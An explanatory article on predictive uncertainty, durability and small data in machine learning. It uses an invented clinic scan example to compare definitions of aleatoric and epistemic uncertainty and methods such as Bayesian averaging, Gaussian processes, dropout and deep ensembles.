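# Uncertainty, durability and learning from small data in AI systems

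## Learned models and three questions about relying on them

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use learned models to look for disease in scans, and banks use them to score loan applications. Language models, which write text in response to instructions, are learned models too. People usually judge a learned model by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right.

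High accuracy is not enough reason to rely on a model. Its errors may look exactly like its correct answers. It may get worse in the months after people start using it. The model and its accuracy figure may also be based on so few examples that luck could explain a good result. Researchers study these problems under separate names. *Predictive uncertainty* is how much doubt there is about a model's prediction for a particular input. *Durability* is how well a model's accuracy and uncertainty estimates hold up over time and through updates. *Small data* means too few relevant labelled examples to determine what the model should predict without further assumptions.

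### From examples to a model

A program that sorts a list of numbers does its task directly. In machine learning, a learning algorithm processes data to produce a model, which then does the task (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*). The model's answer is one of several classes in classification, such as diseased or healthy, and a number in regression.

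The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, is about the simplest example of a learned model. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe a machine with 400 photosensors that sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. It multiplied each pixel's value by a coefficient and added up the products. A positive total meant one class, and a zero or negative total meant the other. Whenever the machine misclassified an image, a rule added that image's pixel values to the coefficients or subtracted them, depending on the image's correct class. The coefficients are the model's *parameters*, and training is the process of setting them. A modern neural network computes a far more complex function with millions or billions of parameters. The perceptron's rule is nonetheless an early instance of the stochastic gradient method, which is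 still the main way to train models.

In general terms, training starts from $n$ examples, each a pair of an input $x_i$ (a scan) and a label $y_i$ (the correct answer). A *loss function* puts a cost on each mistake, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training looks for a model $f$ with a low average loss on the examples, which Hardt and Recht write as

$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i).$$

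With the 0-or-1 loss this is simply the error rate on the training examples. Users care about something else, the expected loss $R[f]$ over the whole population of cases that the model could meet. An identity connects the two:

$$R[f] = R_S[f] + \big(R[f] - R_S[f]\big).$$

The identity is trivial, as Hardt and Recht admit, but it separates two tasks, reducing the first term and keeping the bracket small. The bracket, which they call the *generalization gap*, measures how much worse the model does on fresh cases than on the ones it learned from. Training can reduce the first term and still leave this gap wide, because a flexible model may in effect memorise its examples, a failure known as overfitting. A small gap alone doesn't make a model good, because a model that gives the same answer every time does equally badly on old and new cases.

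### The clinic

This example and its numbers are invented. A clinic wants a model that reads scans for signs of one disease. The clinic has 700 scans, each from a different patient, and doctors have established the correct label for each scan. The clinic divides the scans before training any model.

| Data | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 300 labelled scans | Setting the model's parameters |
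| Calibration set | 100 labelled scans | Checking and adjusting the model's probabilities |
| Test set | 300 labelled scans, 30 of which show disease | Estimating performance on new patients |
| Feedback after deployment | 20 confirmed outcomes a week | Finding out whether performance lasts |

The test scans are *held out*, meaning they are not used in training. Because the model is fixed once training ends and does not depend on these scans, measuring its error on them is ordinary estimation of a mean, as described in *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Its error on the training scans is a biased estimate because the model depends on those scans.

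Developers can easily spoil a test set without training on it. Suppose the clinic builds twenty versions of the model and keeps the one with the best test score. That score is then partly due to luck. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, therefore count any data that guide such a choice as development data, whatever the developers call them. Many projects set aside a *validation set* for choosing among versions. The clinic has none, so it must choose using only the 300 training scans.

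The calibration set exists for a similar reason. To check whether a model's probabilities match how often disease occurs, the clinic needs labelled scans that were not used in training. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) spells out this requirement. The clinic has 700 scans in all, so each one used for checking leaves one fewer to learn from.

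All of this depends on an assumption about where the scans come from. A *distribution* describes which cases turn up and how often, such as how common the disease is, how old the patients are and which scanner took the scan. The usual assumption is that the examples are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., meaning that each case is drawn from the same distribution and no draw influences another. If future patients come from that distribution too, the test score is a fair estimate of how well the model will do on them.

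Examples in a dataset are independent less often than one might think. Baygin and colleagues describe 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. Segments from one person resemble each other, so they count as only 30 independent units when estimating how well a model will do on a new person. If one person's segments appear in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising the person. The invented clinic avoids this problem because it has one scan per patient. A real clinic with two scans of the same patient would have to keep both in the same set.

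The "identically distributed" assumption fails whenever the conditions in which a model is used differ from those its data came from, which is called *distribution shift*. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned on San Francisco's roads and then meets snow in Boston. Introductory course notes from Princeton take the strict view that a model's predictions are valid only for data from the distribution behind its training data. Models do often work somewhat outside that distribution, but the test score gives no reason to expect it.

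The clinic also cannot rely on an accuracy figure measured elsewhere. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the ranking of image models on one dataset has carried over surprisingly well to others, but their accuracy figures have not, even between similar datasets. A published comparison may therefore help the clinic choose a model, but the clinic cannot use it to predict how many of its own patients the model will get wrong. With language models, it is also hard to be sure that test data was held out. Developers train them on vast collections of web text, so an outside tester usually cannot tell whether the training data included the test questions or something close to them.

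### What an average leaves out

Suppose the clinic's model classifies 276 of the 300 test scans correctly, an accuracy of 92%. A model that calls every patient healthy would get 270 right, or 90%, and would miss all 30 patients who are ill. The clinic's model makes 24 errors, which could all be false alarms or could all be missed cases of disease. Clinics therefore also look at *recall*, the share of diseased scans that the model finds, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct. These measures are more informative than accuracy, but they are still averages over a group, and a doctor has to assess one patient's scan.

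For the single scan, most classifiers offer a probability output, which gives each possible class a number between 0 and 1. The numbers add up to 1, and a cut-off turns them into an answer. With a cut-off of 0.5, a disease score of 0.3 becomes "healthy", which discards information. Rudner and Toner compare an eye scan with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease and one with a 30% chance. Neither counts as "likely diseased", but a doctor would probably order further tests for only the second patient.

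A model's confidence score may not be reliable. Training mostly rewards correct outputs, with some penalty for being confident and wrong. Rudner and Toner point out that nothing in this process ensures that answers with a score of 99.9% are right more often than answers with a score of 95%. The output format is also a problem. In their example, a program that reads handwritten postal codes encounters a squashed bug on the page. It has no way to express "none of the above", so it must spread its full probability over the ten digits.

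A useful score separates the likely errors from the rest. Suppose two models are equally accurate, each wrong on 24 of the 300 test scans, and the clinic sends the 50 scans with the lowest confidence scores to a radiologist. With the first model, those 50 scans include 20 of the 24 errors. The remaining 250 contain 4 errors, a rate of 1.6%. The second model's scores are unrelated to its errors, so the 50 scans contain about 4 errors and the other 250 contain about 20. The error rate among those 250 is still about 8%, so the radiologist's review has done almost nothing for those patients.

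Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be helpful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but is unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

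### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and trust

Writers on AI use these words loosely and sometimes in conflicting senses. NIST, the US standards institute, collects reasonable reference definitions from international standards in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is revising. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances".

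Reliability, unlike accuracy, is defined over a period of time and against a requirement. No classifier works "without failure" if every wrong answer counts as a failure, so someone has to specify what the clinic requires. For example, the model might have to miss at most one diseased scan in twenty, or pass doubtful scans to a person. The 92% from the test set was measured on one group of scans on one occasion, and a model could achieve it and still fail both requirements.

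Philosophers often use "reliability" differently from engineers. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), reliability closely tracks accuracy, because the probability that a person who believes the model's output thereby believes something true equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". Much of the disagreement is verbal, since accuracy covers a good part of what an engineer means by reliability if the relevant situations include next year's patients and a scanner the clinic has not bought yet. But nobody can measure that accuracy with today's test set, and the result would still be an average.

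Others define reliability broadly. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes correct outputs, the assessment of uncertainty, robustness and the interception of errors. Corso and Karamadian (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, scored more than 500 models on five properties, only one of which was accuracy on data like the training data. They found that designing for one property does not necessarily limit the others. NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The two claims are compatible, and together they suggest that developers should measure both accuracy and robustness.

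Trust is a person's attitude toward a model rather than a property of the model. A doctor can trust a bad model or ignore a good one without changing its error rate. NIST treats trustworthiness as a social concept, with validity and reliability as a necessary condition and the base for other characteristics such as safety, privacy and fairness. A reliable model may therefore still not merit trust, for instance if it exposes patients' records.

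### Three questions

Whether the clinic should rely on the model depends on three questions. Does the model signal its likely errors? Will its performance last? Is it based on enough evidence?

The question about errors is whether the scores sort the scans as the better of the two imagined models did. A score can be low because the scan is ambiguous to any reader or because it is unlike anything in the training set.

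The question about lasting performance arises because most models stop learning when training ends. Their parameters then stay fixed and reflect only past data, which *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) lists as a risk to accuracy and reliability whenever the underlying data change. If the clinic replaces its scanner or begins to see older patients, the model's parameters will not adjust.

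Building a model and judging it both require enough data. Adel, McCrory and colleagues note that a brain scan can contain around a million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), so a large neural network trained on only a moderate number of scans would probably overfit. The clinic's estimate of recall is based on 30 diseased scans, so each one changes it by more than three percentage points. Splitting the same 700 scans differently could have produced a noticeably different score, which is why *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says the result of a single split may be a matter of "sampling luck".

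Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar list in *Plex*. They wanted a reliable model to represent its own uncertainty, generalize robustly to new scenarios and adapt efficiently to new data, all at once. Adapting efficiently means learning quickly from few examples, which is narrower than having enough evidence, since a model can adapt quickly to ten examples that happen to be misleading. Their models had at most a billion parameters, which is small by present standards, but reliability is still a problem in larger models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability alongside much larger gains in accuracy.

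High-stakes use may not always require a good answer to all three questions. Durability does not matter, for example, in a model used only once, to sort an archive of old scans. The case for asking the three questions together is stronger for a model in continued use, because a weakness on one question makes the others harder to answer.

A training set of 300 scans may include few or no examples of a rare form of the disease, and the model's scores for a patient with that form are then close to guesswork. If disease is as common in the calibration set as in the test set, about 10 of the 100 calibration scans show it, so the clinic has little evidence for how far to trust a high disease score. A later change, such as a new scanner, can make the scores less reliable as well as the answers less accurate, so the scores may stop being a useful warning just when errors increase. Rudner and Toner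 stress that nothing guarantees that a well-calibrated model will stay so on data that differ meaningfully from its training data.

Slow feedback can then hide the decline. Suppose the weekly outcomes come from a random sample of patients, although in practice doctors tend to follow up the suspicious cases. A model with a steady error rate of 8% makes 1.6 errors on average in a week's 20 cases, but by chance it makes three or more in about one week out of five. If its error rate rises to 15%, it averages three errors a week. The clinic can therefore learn very little from a single week with three errors. Collecting as many outcomes as the test set contained takes 15 weeks, and the resulting error rate mixes patients from before and after any change during that time.

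Retraining brings back the shortage of examples. When the new scanner arrives, the clinic has no labelled scans from it, and gains at most twenty a week. Until it has enough, the clinic must choose between an old model trained on different images and a new one trained on very few.

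## Uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from ignorance

Suppose the clinic's model gives two scans the same disease score, 0.5. One scan is blurred in the area needed for the diagnosis, and any radiologist would hesitate over it. The other is sharp but shows a rare form of the disease that appears in none of the 300 training scans. The uncertainty about the blurred scan is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. More examples of the same kind would not remove it. The rare form creates *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more or better data.

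A radiologist should look at both scans today, but the clinic's next steps should differ. For the blurred scan, the clinic needs a better image, a different test, or a doctor willing to decide despite the doubt, because labelling another thousand blurred scans will not make this one clearer. For the rare form, labelled examples would help, so the clinic has a reason to find some. The distinction is worth making if it reliably points to different actions like these. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and even about which doubts each term covers.

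### Splitting the total

A single score of 0.5 can't show which kind of doubt produced it, but comparing the answers of several models can. Developers may, for instance, train the same network a few times from different random starting points. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the models to a group of doctors. The doubt is aleatoric if every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic if the doctors confidently give contradictory diagnoses.

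The usual way to put numbers on this uses *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability is. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$ of yes,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The unit is the bit. A probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, and a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. For $M$ models that give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the decomposition is

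$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the models' own entropies. The remainder, $I(y;\theta)$, is the *mutual information* between the answer $y$ and the parameters $\theta$. It is how much the uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if we learned which model was right.

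| Disease probability from each model | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in the top three rows, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. When all four models predict 0.5, learning which one is right would not reduce the uncertainty, so the whole bit is aleatoric. When two predict 0.99 and two predict 0.01, learning which one is right would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.08, so about 0.92 is epistemic.

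The other two rows show the limits of the formula. When the models give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, yet most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric because each prediction is itself fairly uncertain. When four models agree on 0.99, the formula gives almost no uncertainty of either kind, whether or not the patient is ill. Models trained on the same 300 scans can easily share a mistake, which mutual information misses because it only measures disagreement.

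### Two opposite hypotheses

The formula is one of several definitions of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the popular definitions contradict each other even in toy examples. In their simplest case, a learner estimates the probability $\theta$ that the answer is yes for a single input with two possible answers. After training, it has ruled out every value except $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$. In the clinic, this would be a scan pattern that either always means disease or never does, when the data don't favour either possibility.

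If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement, this learner has as much of it as possible. Its two hypotheses give opposite answers with complete confidence, and the mutual information is 1 bit. But according to Kirchhof and colleagues, Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that epistemic uncertainty must shrink as the set of plausible models shrinks. Only two models remain out of a continuum, so on this view the learner has almost no epistemic uncertainty. A learner would have the most if it considered every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally plausible. That learner's mutual information is only 0.28 bits, so the two definitions rank the two learners in opposite orders.

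A third school measures epistemic uncertainty by how far an input lies from the training data. By that measure, the epistemic uncertainty in this example could be high or low, because we don't know how many training cases resembled this one.

The two measures conflict partly because they serve different purposes. Counting the surviving models measures how much the learner has already ruled out, and this learner has nearly finished, since one confirmed case would settle the matter. A doctor deciding whether to act on the prediction today needs the disagreement figure, which measures how much the remaining ignorance affects that prediction. Reporting almost no epistemic uncertainty beside a prediction that is effectively 50/50 would be badly misleading.

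### Error from too simple a model

The boundary of aleatoric uncertainty is also hard to define. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a developer who fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line misses by a wide margin in places, and no amount of extra data will fix this, so it is unclear whether the remaining error counts as irreducible.

Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that even the best model in the chosen class would make with infinite data. Under this definition, the misfit from fitting a straight line to curved data is aleatoric, and all epistemic uncertainty disappears as the data grow without limit. Others define aleatoric uncertainty as what no model of any kind could predict from the given inputs. They don't count the misfit as aleatoric, because a developer can remove it by replacing the line with a curve. Many frameworks then define epistemic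 uncertainty as whatever is left over, so the choice of definition changes both categories. A developer who classifies the misfit as irreducible has no reason to try a better model.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, put the misfit on the epistemic side. They start from the expected error of the model actually in use, averaged over all the functions that could still be the true one given the data. For squared error this splits into three terms:

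$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{spread of plausible functions} + (\text{gap})^2.$$

The gap is the distance between the model's prediction and the average of the plausible functions. Wizgall and colleagues count both the spread and the squared gap as epistemic. This seems the better convention for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, because a large gap makes the prediction wrong whether or not the gap is called epistemic. But disagreement among models estimates only the spread. If every model is too simple, the models can agree closely on a bad answer, as in the last row of the table.

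The boundary also depends on the choice of inputs. Heiss and colleagues consider predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, which looks like noise, but adding the location explains much of the difference. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, because the same variability can count as either kind of uncertainty depending on the model class and the features. The split still isn't arbitrary, because once the inputs and the kind of model are fixed, there is a fact about how much uncertainty more examples would remove.

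### More data from the wrong place

Even then, "more examples" is ambiguous. The standard description of epistemic uncertainty is that it "can be explained away given enough data" (Kendall and Gal, 2017). Young proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) that this description and the mutual-information measure can't both be right in every case.

The proof uses a small example with two kinds of input, A and B. Each label for A is a fair coin flip. A single hidden coin flip decided whether the labels for B are all 0 or all 1. All the training data come from A, and the model has to predict a label for B. A person who knew the hidden flip would be certain of the label, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit. A single example of B would remove that bit of uncertainty, but a million more examples of A would not reduce it, because they carry no information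 about the hidden flip.

Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can reduce and a part that only a different source can reduce. One could object that "enough data" always meant data of a suitable kind. Young accepts that the definition holds on this reading, but argues that the reading changes the definition, since practitioners who use it nearly always mean more data from the source they already have.

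Real data usually include a few examples of B. Young shows that the uncertainty then does fall with more data, but the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is B's share of the examples. If one scan in a thousand shows the rare form, a training set of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The clinic would do better to ask a specialist hospital for a few of these scans than to keep labelling its own.

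### How far the estimates separate in practice

Even if the definitions were settled, a developer would still need two estimates that behave differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the standard formulas mostly do not produce them.

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty and tested them on two standard collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and the much smaller CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, every method started from the same pretrained network, and they repeated each method's best configuration with five random seeds. For the twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions the entropy formula can split, they calculated the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates across the test images. A rank correlation of 1 means the two estimates put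 the images in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

On ImageNet, the correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods reached at least 0.93. Kirchhof, who worked on both papers, later gave the overall range as 0.8 to 0.999. At such values, the two estimates provide nearly the same information. Kirchhof and colleagues add that the aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images, which is what epistemic estimates are meant to do.

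The high correlation partly reflects a real relationship, since ambiguous pictures are scarcer in ImageNet's training data and models therefore learn less about them. To see how much this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the estimated aleatoric uncertainty with the actual disagreement among people who had labelled the same picture. This disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.45 with the models' epistemic estimates. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's output and a measure of how far a picture's internal representation lies from those of the training pictures. The distance measure was helped by being tuned on examples of unfamiliar pictures, which here were corrupted in the same way as those in the test. Its advantage vanished when the corruption became more severe. The result shows that low correlation is possible, but not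 that the problem is solved.

Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the formulas fail because both estimates come from the same set of outputs. A network's probabilities tend to be flatter for an unfamiliar picture, which raises the average entropy, so the formula gives a high estimate of ambiguity even when no person would find the picture ambiguous. A model that has learned too little about an input also can't reliably estimate how noisy that input is.

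In a newer study of regression tasks, Wizgall and colleagues, again including Mucsányi, conclude that entanglement is less severe than earlier work reported, at least when epistemic uncertainty means the spread of plausible functions. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the answers from random processes, so that they could calculate the true uncertainty and compare 17 methods against it. The true noise and the true spread had a correlation of 0.42. For nearly all the methods, the correlation between the two estimates was at most 0.15 higher. When they also counted the gap as epistemic, the excess was larger, between about 0.1 and 0.4 for all but one method. The study included no classification tasks, so its results don't contradict the ImageNet figures.

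Low entanglement also doesn't make an estimate accurate. In the same study, the methods' epistemic estimates had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.69 with the truth, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric estimates, which suggests that uncertainty from ignorance is harder to estimate than uncertainty from noise.

Epistemic uncertainty is also harder to test on real data, where nobody knows the true value. Researchers often check instead whether epistemic estimates are higher on unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues tried this by training models on white wines and testing them on red. When the red wines lay far from the training data, the methods that detected them best also had the most accurate epistemic estimates. When the researchers compared red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, how well a method detected the red wines had little or no relation to the accuracy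 of its estimates. A method that does well on one test of unfamiliar inputs may therefore do poorly on another.

Some developers separate the two estimates better by training them on different targets. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks with separate parameters for each estimate, one trained to predict the model's own errors and the other to predict ambiguity in the labels. Across five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without hurting accuracy. The approach needs data that record ambiguity. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports related experiments in which aleatoric estimates followed human disagreement only where the dataset included labels from several people. The clinic has one label per scan,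 so it would have to pay for second and third opinions before using this approach.

Larger networks may make this problem worse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites earlier work which found that epistemic estimates can shrink towards zero as networks grow, so that total uncertainty tracks only the aleatoric part.

### When the system can ask a question

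In the examples so far the input was fixed, as with a scan, but a language model in conversation can ask for more information. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" The release date depends on the country, which the user has not named, so several answers are correct and more training data would not narrow them down. By the usual definition this uncertainty is aleatoric, but the system can remove it by asking which country the user means.

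One can argue that the reply doesn't reduce any aleatoric uncertainty, because the conversation before it and the conversation after it are different inputs, each with its own fixed amount. This is consistent, and statisticians would treat a new column in a table of data the same way. Kirchhof and colleagues answer that the argument is weaker for a conversation. A new column changes the form of every input, but a chatbot's input is a string of text both before and after the reply, and the system could have foreseen that asking would help. They borrow a suggestion from the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009 that such uncertainty is epistemic as long as someone intends to reduce it and becomes aleatoric when they stop, which makes the classification depend on what people decide to investigate.

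Outside conversation, a radiologist who can order a second image from another angle is in the same position as the chatbot. The uncertainty from the blurred scan at the start of this section is irreducible only if the clinic decides not to take more images. Language models face this problem more often and can resolve it more easily. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a dataset of real Google queries were ambiguous in this way.

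For language models, then, "reducible" uncertainty can call for very different remedies. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, list retrieving documents and further training on specialised text among the ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty. Neither would help with the film question, and asking the user to clarify would not supply a fact the model never learned. Ou and colleagues consider the two-way split too crude for these systems. They prefer to sort uncertainty by where it enters: the wording of the input, the model's parameters, the probabilities for each next piece of text, or the procedure that picks the output from those probabilities.

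### Where the distinction still guides action

Kirchhof and colleagues are willing to keep the terms but ask anyone who uses them to define them and state the purpose. They accept that the terms quickly convey the intention behind a method, and that the distinction still matters in training, above all when developers choose which examples to label next.

Some applications don't need to distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. A clinic that wants to send doubtful scans to a radiologist can refer a scan when it lies too far from the training data or when the model's output is too close to 0.5. Either condition is enough for a referral, so the clinic doesn't have to decide which kind of uncertainty it measures.

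Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can also improve predictions when the separation is imperfect. Heiss and colleagues adjust a group of models with two constants, one for how confident each model is and one for how much the models disagree. The usual correction has a single constant that makes every prediction more cautious or every prediction less so, so it can't fix models that are too confident on unfamiliar inputs and too hesitant on familiar ones. On text classification tasks, the average penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability was up to 15% lower with two constants than with established methods. In some cases, five models adjusted this way did better than fifty adjusted with a single constant. These are the best results from a preliminary version of the work, but the gains in prediction don't depend on settling what the two components really are.

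The strongest case is still choosing which data to collect. Suppose the clinic can afford expert labels for twenty more scans. If it picks the scans with the highest total uncertainty, it may choose only blurred images, each with a full bit of uncertainty that a label will do little to reduce in similar cases. Picking the scans on which the models disagree most favours those where a label would show which models are wrong, provided that the disagreement estimate does not just track total uncertainty. This method can still choose only among the scans the clinic has. If none of them shows the rare form, the clinic has to look elsewhere, and no score calculated on its own scans will reveal that.

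## Methods for estimating what a model does not know

Training gives the clinic one set of parameters, but many other sets would fit its 300 scans about as well and give different predictions for some new patients. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty try to estimate how much these predictions differ. They vary in how many parameter sets they examine and how much computing they need. Another group of methods needs less computing and measures how far a new input lies from the training data instead of comparing parameter sets.

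### Averaging over all the models

The textbook approach is *Bayesian model averaging*. It starts from a *prior*, which gives each possible setting of the parameters $\theta$ a probability before anyone has seen the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability which that setting gave to the observed labels, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*, $p(\theta \mid D)$, where $D$ is the training data. The prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over all the settings, weighted by the posterior:

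$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

Suppose a model has only two possible parameter settings, equally likely at the start, and the first gives the training labels three times the probability that the second does. Their posterior probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. If the first predicts disease with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the combined prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The epistemic part of the entropy decomposition comes from the disagreement between the two predictions. More data would normally shift the weight towards one setting, and the epistemic part would shrink.

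Heiss and colleagues point out that such predictions would be well calibrated if the prior were the true one, but nobody knows the true prior. Averaging also can't make up for a poor set of candidates. If both settings are wrong, more data will usually push the posterior towards the less wrong one until almost no uncertainty remains. The integral also has one dimension for every parameter, so nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network with millions of parameters.

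### One observation and a Gaussian process

The calculation has an exact answer for regression with a *Gaussian process*, a model that puts probabilities directly on functions. It does this using a *kernel*, a formula for how similar a function's values at two inputs should be. A common kernel is $k(d) = e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs and the *length scale* $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity fades. With this kernel, the function's value at every input has a variance of 1 before any data arrive.

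Now add one observation with a noise variance of 0.1. At distance $d$ from it, the variance of the function's value falls to

$$v(d) = 1 - \frac{k(d)^2}{1 + 0.1} = 1 - \frac{e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}{1.1}.$$

| Distance from the observation | Variance, length scale 1 | Variance, length scale 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.67 |

With a length scale of 1, the model's uncertainty is low at the observation but almost the same at distance 3 as it was before the observation. Repeating the measurement in the same place barely reduces uncertainty elsewhere. Even a million repeats would reduce the variance at distance 1 only from 0.67 to 0.63, and the change at distance 3 would be negligible. This is an easily checked example of Young's point about data from the wrong source.

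The right-hand column shows how much of this depends on the assumed length scale. A length scale of 3 reduces the variance at distance 3 from nearly 1 to 0.67, and a single observation isn't enough to determine which length scale is right. The formula doesn't include the observed value, so even a measurement far from what the user expected would leave the variance unchanged unless the user re-estimated the length scale or the noise.

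Exact Gaussian processes suit small datasets because the standard calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of examples. That is about 27 million steps for the clinic's 300 scans, but the calculation is infeasible for tens of millions of examples. Images are also difficult because differences in raw pixel values are a poor measure of how similar two images are. Shifting a scan slightly to one side changes most of its pixel values without changing the diagnosis.

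### Working outward from one trained network

A *Bayesian neural network* applies model averaging to a network's parameters, using an approximate posterior in place of the exact one. *Variational inference* chooses a simple family of distributions, usually an independent bell curve for each parameter, and adjusts the curves to match the true posterior as closely as possible. Each parameter needs a centre and a width, so the number of values to learn doubles. To make a prediction, the program draws several sets of parameters from the curves and averages their answers. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* instead moves through the possible parameter settings so that, over a long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. It approximates the posterior more accurately but requires far more computation. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 study that ran it at full scale to get a reference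 posterior and found that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from that reference.

The *Laplace approximation* is applied after ordinary training, so the network does not need retraining. It measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A steep rise means that the data determine a parameter precisely, while a gentle one means that other values would fit nearly as well. The method uses these measurements to build a bell curve of plausible parameter values, centred on the trained ones. Covering every parameter requires a table with a row and a column for each, so a network with 25 million parameters would need more than 600 trillion entries. Developers therefore compress the table or treat only the last layer as uncertain. A last layer with 2,000 parameters needs just 4 million entries, but this version treats everything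 the earlier layers extract from the scan as certain.

*Monte Carlo dropout* is easier still. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on a few of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on amounts to a form of variational inference. The clinic would run each scan through the network perhaps fifty times, with different units off each time, and treat the spread of the answers as epistemic uncertainty. This requires no extra training, but each diagnosis takes fifty passes through the network. The share of units switched off also affects how large the estimated uncertainty is, although developers usually choose that share to prevent overfitting.

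Common versions of variational inference, the Laplace approximation and dropout explore only parameter settings close to one solution. A large network has many separate solutions that fit the training data well, with poor settings in between, and these solutions may give quite different predictions for an unfamiliar scan. A method that stays near one solution will miss those differences and understate the uncertainty.

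### Deep ensembles and the 2019 comparison

To build a *deep ensemble*, developers train the same network several times, typically five, from different random starting values and average the predicted probabilities. Separate runs tend to reach different solutions, which Gillis and Trappenberg give as the main reason the method works well. An ensemble of five takes five times the computing to train and run, and five times the storage.

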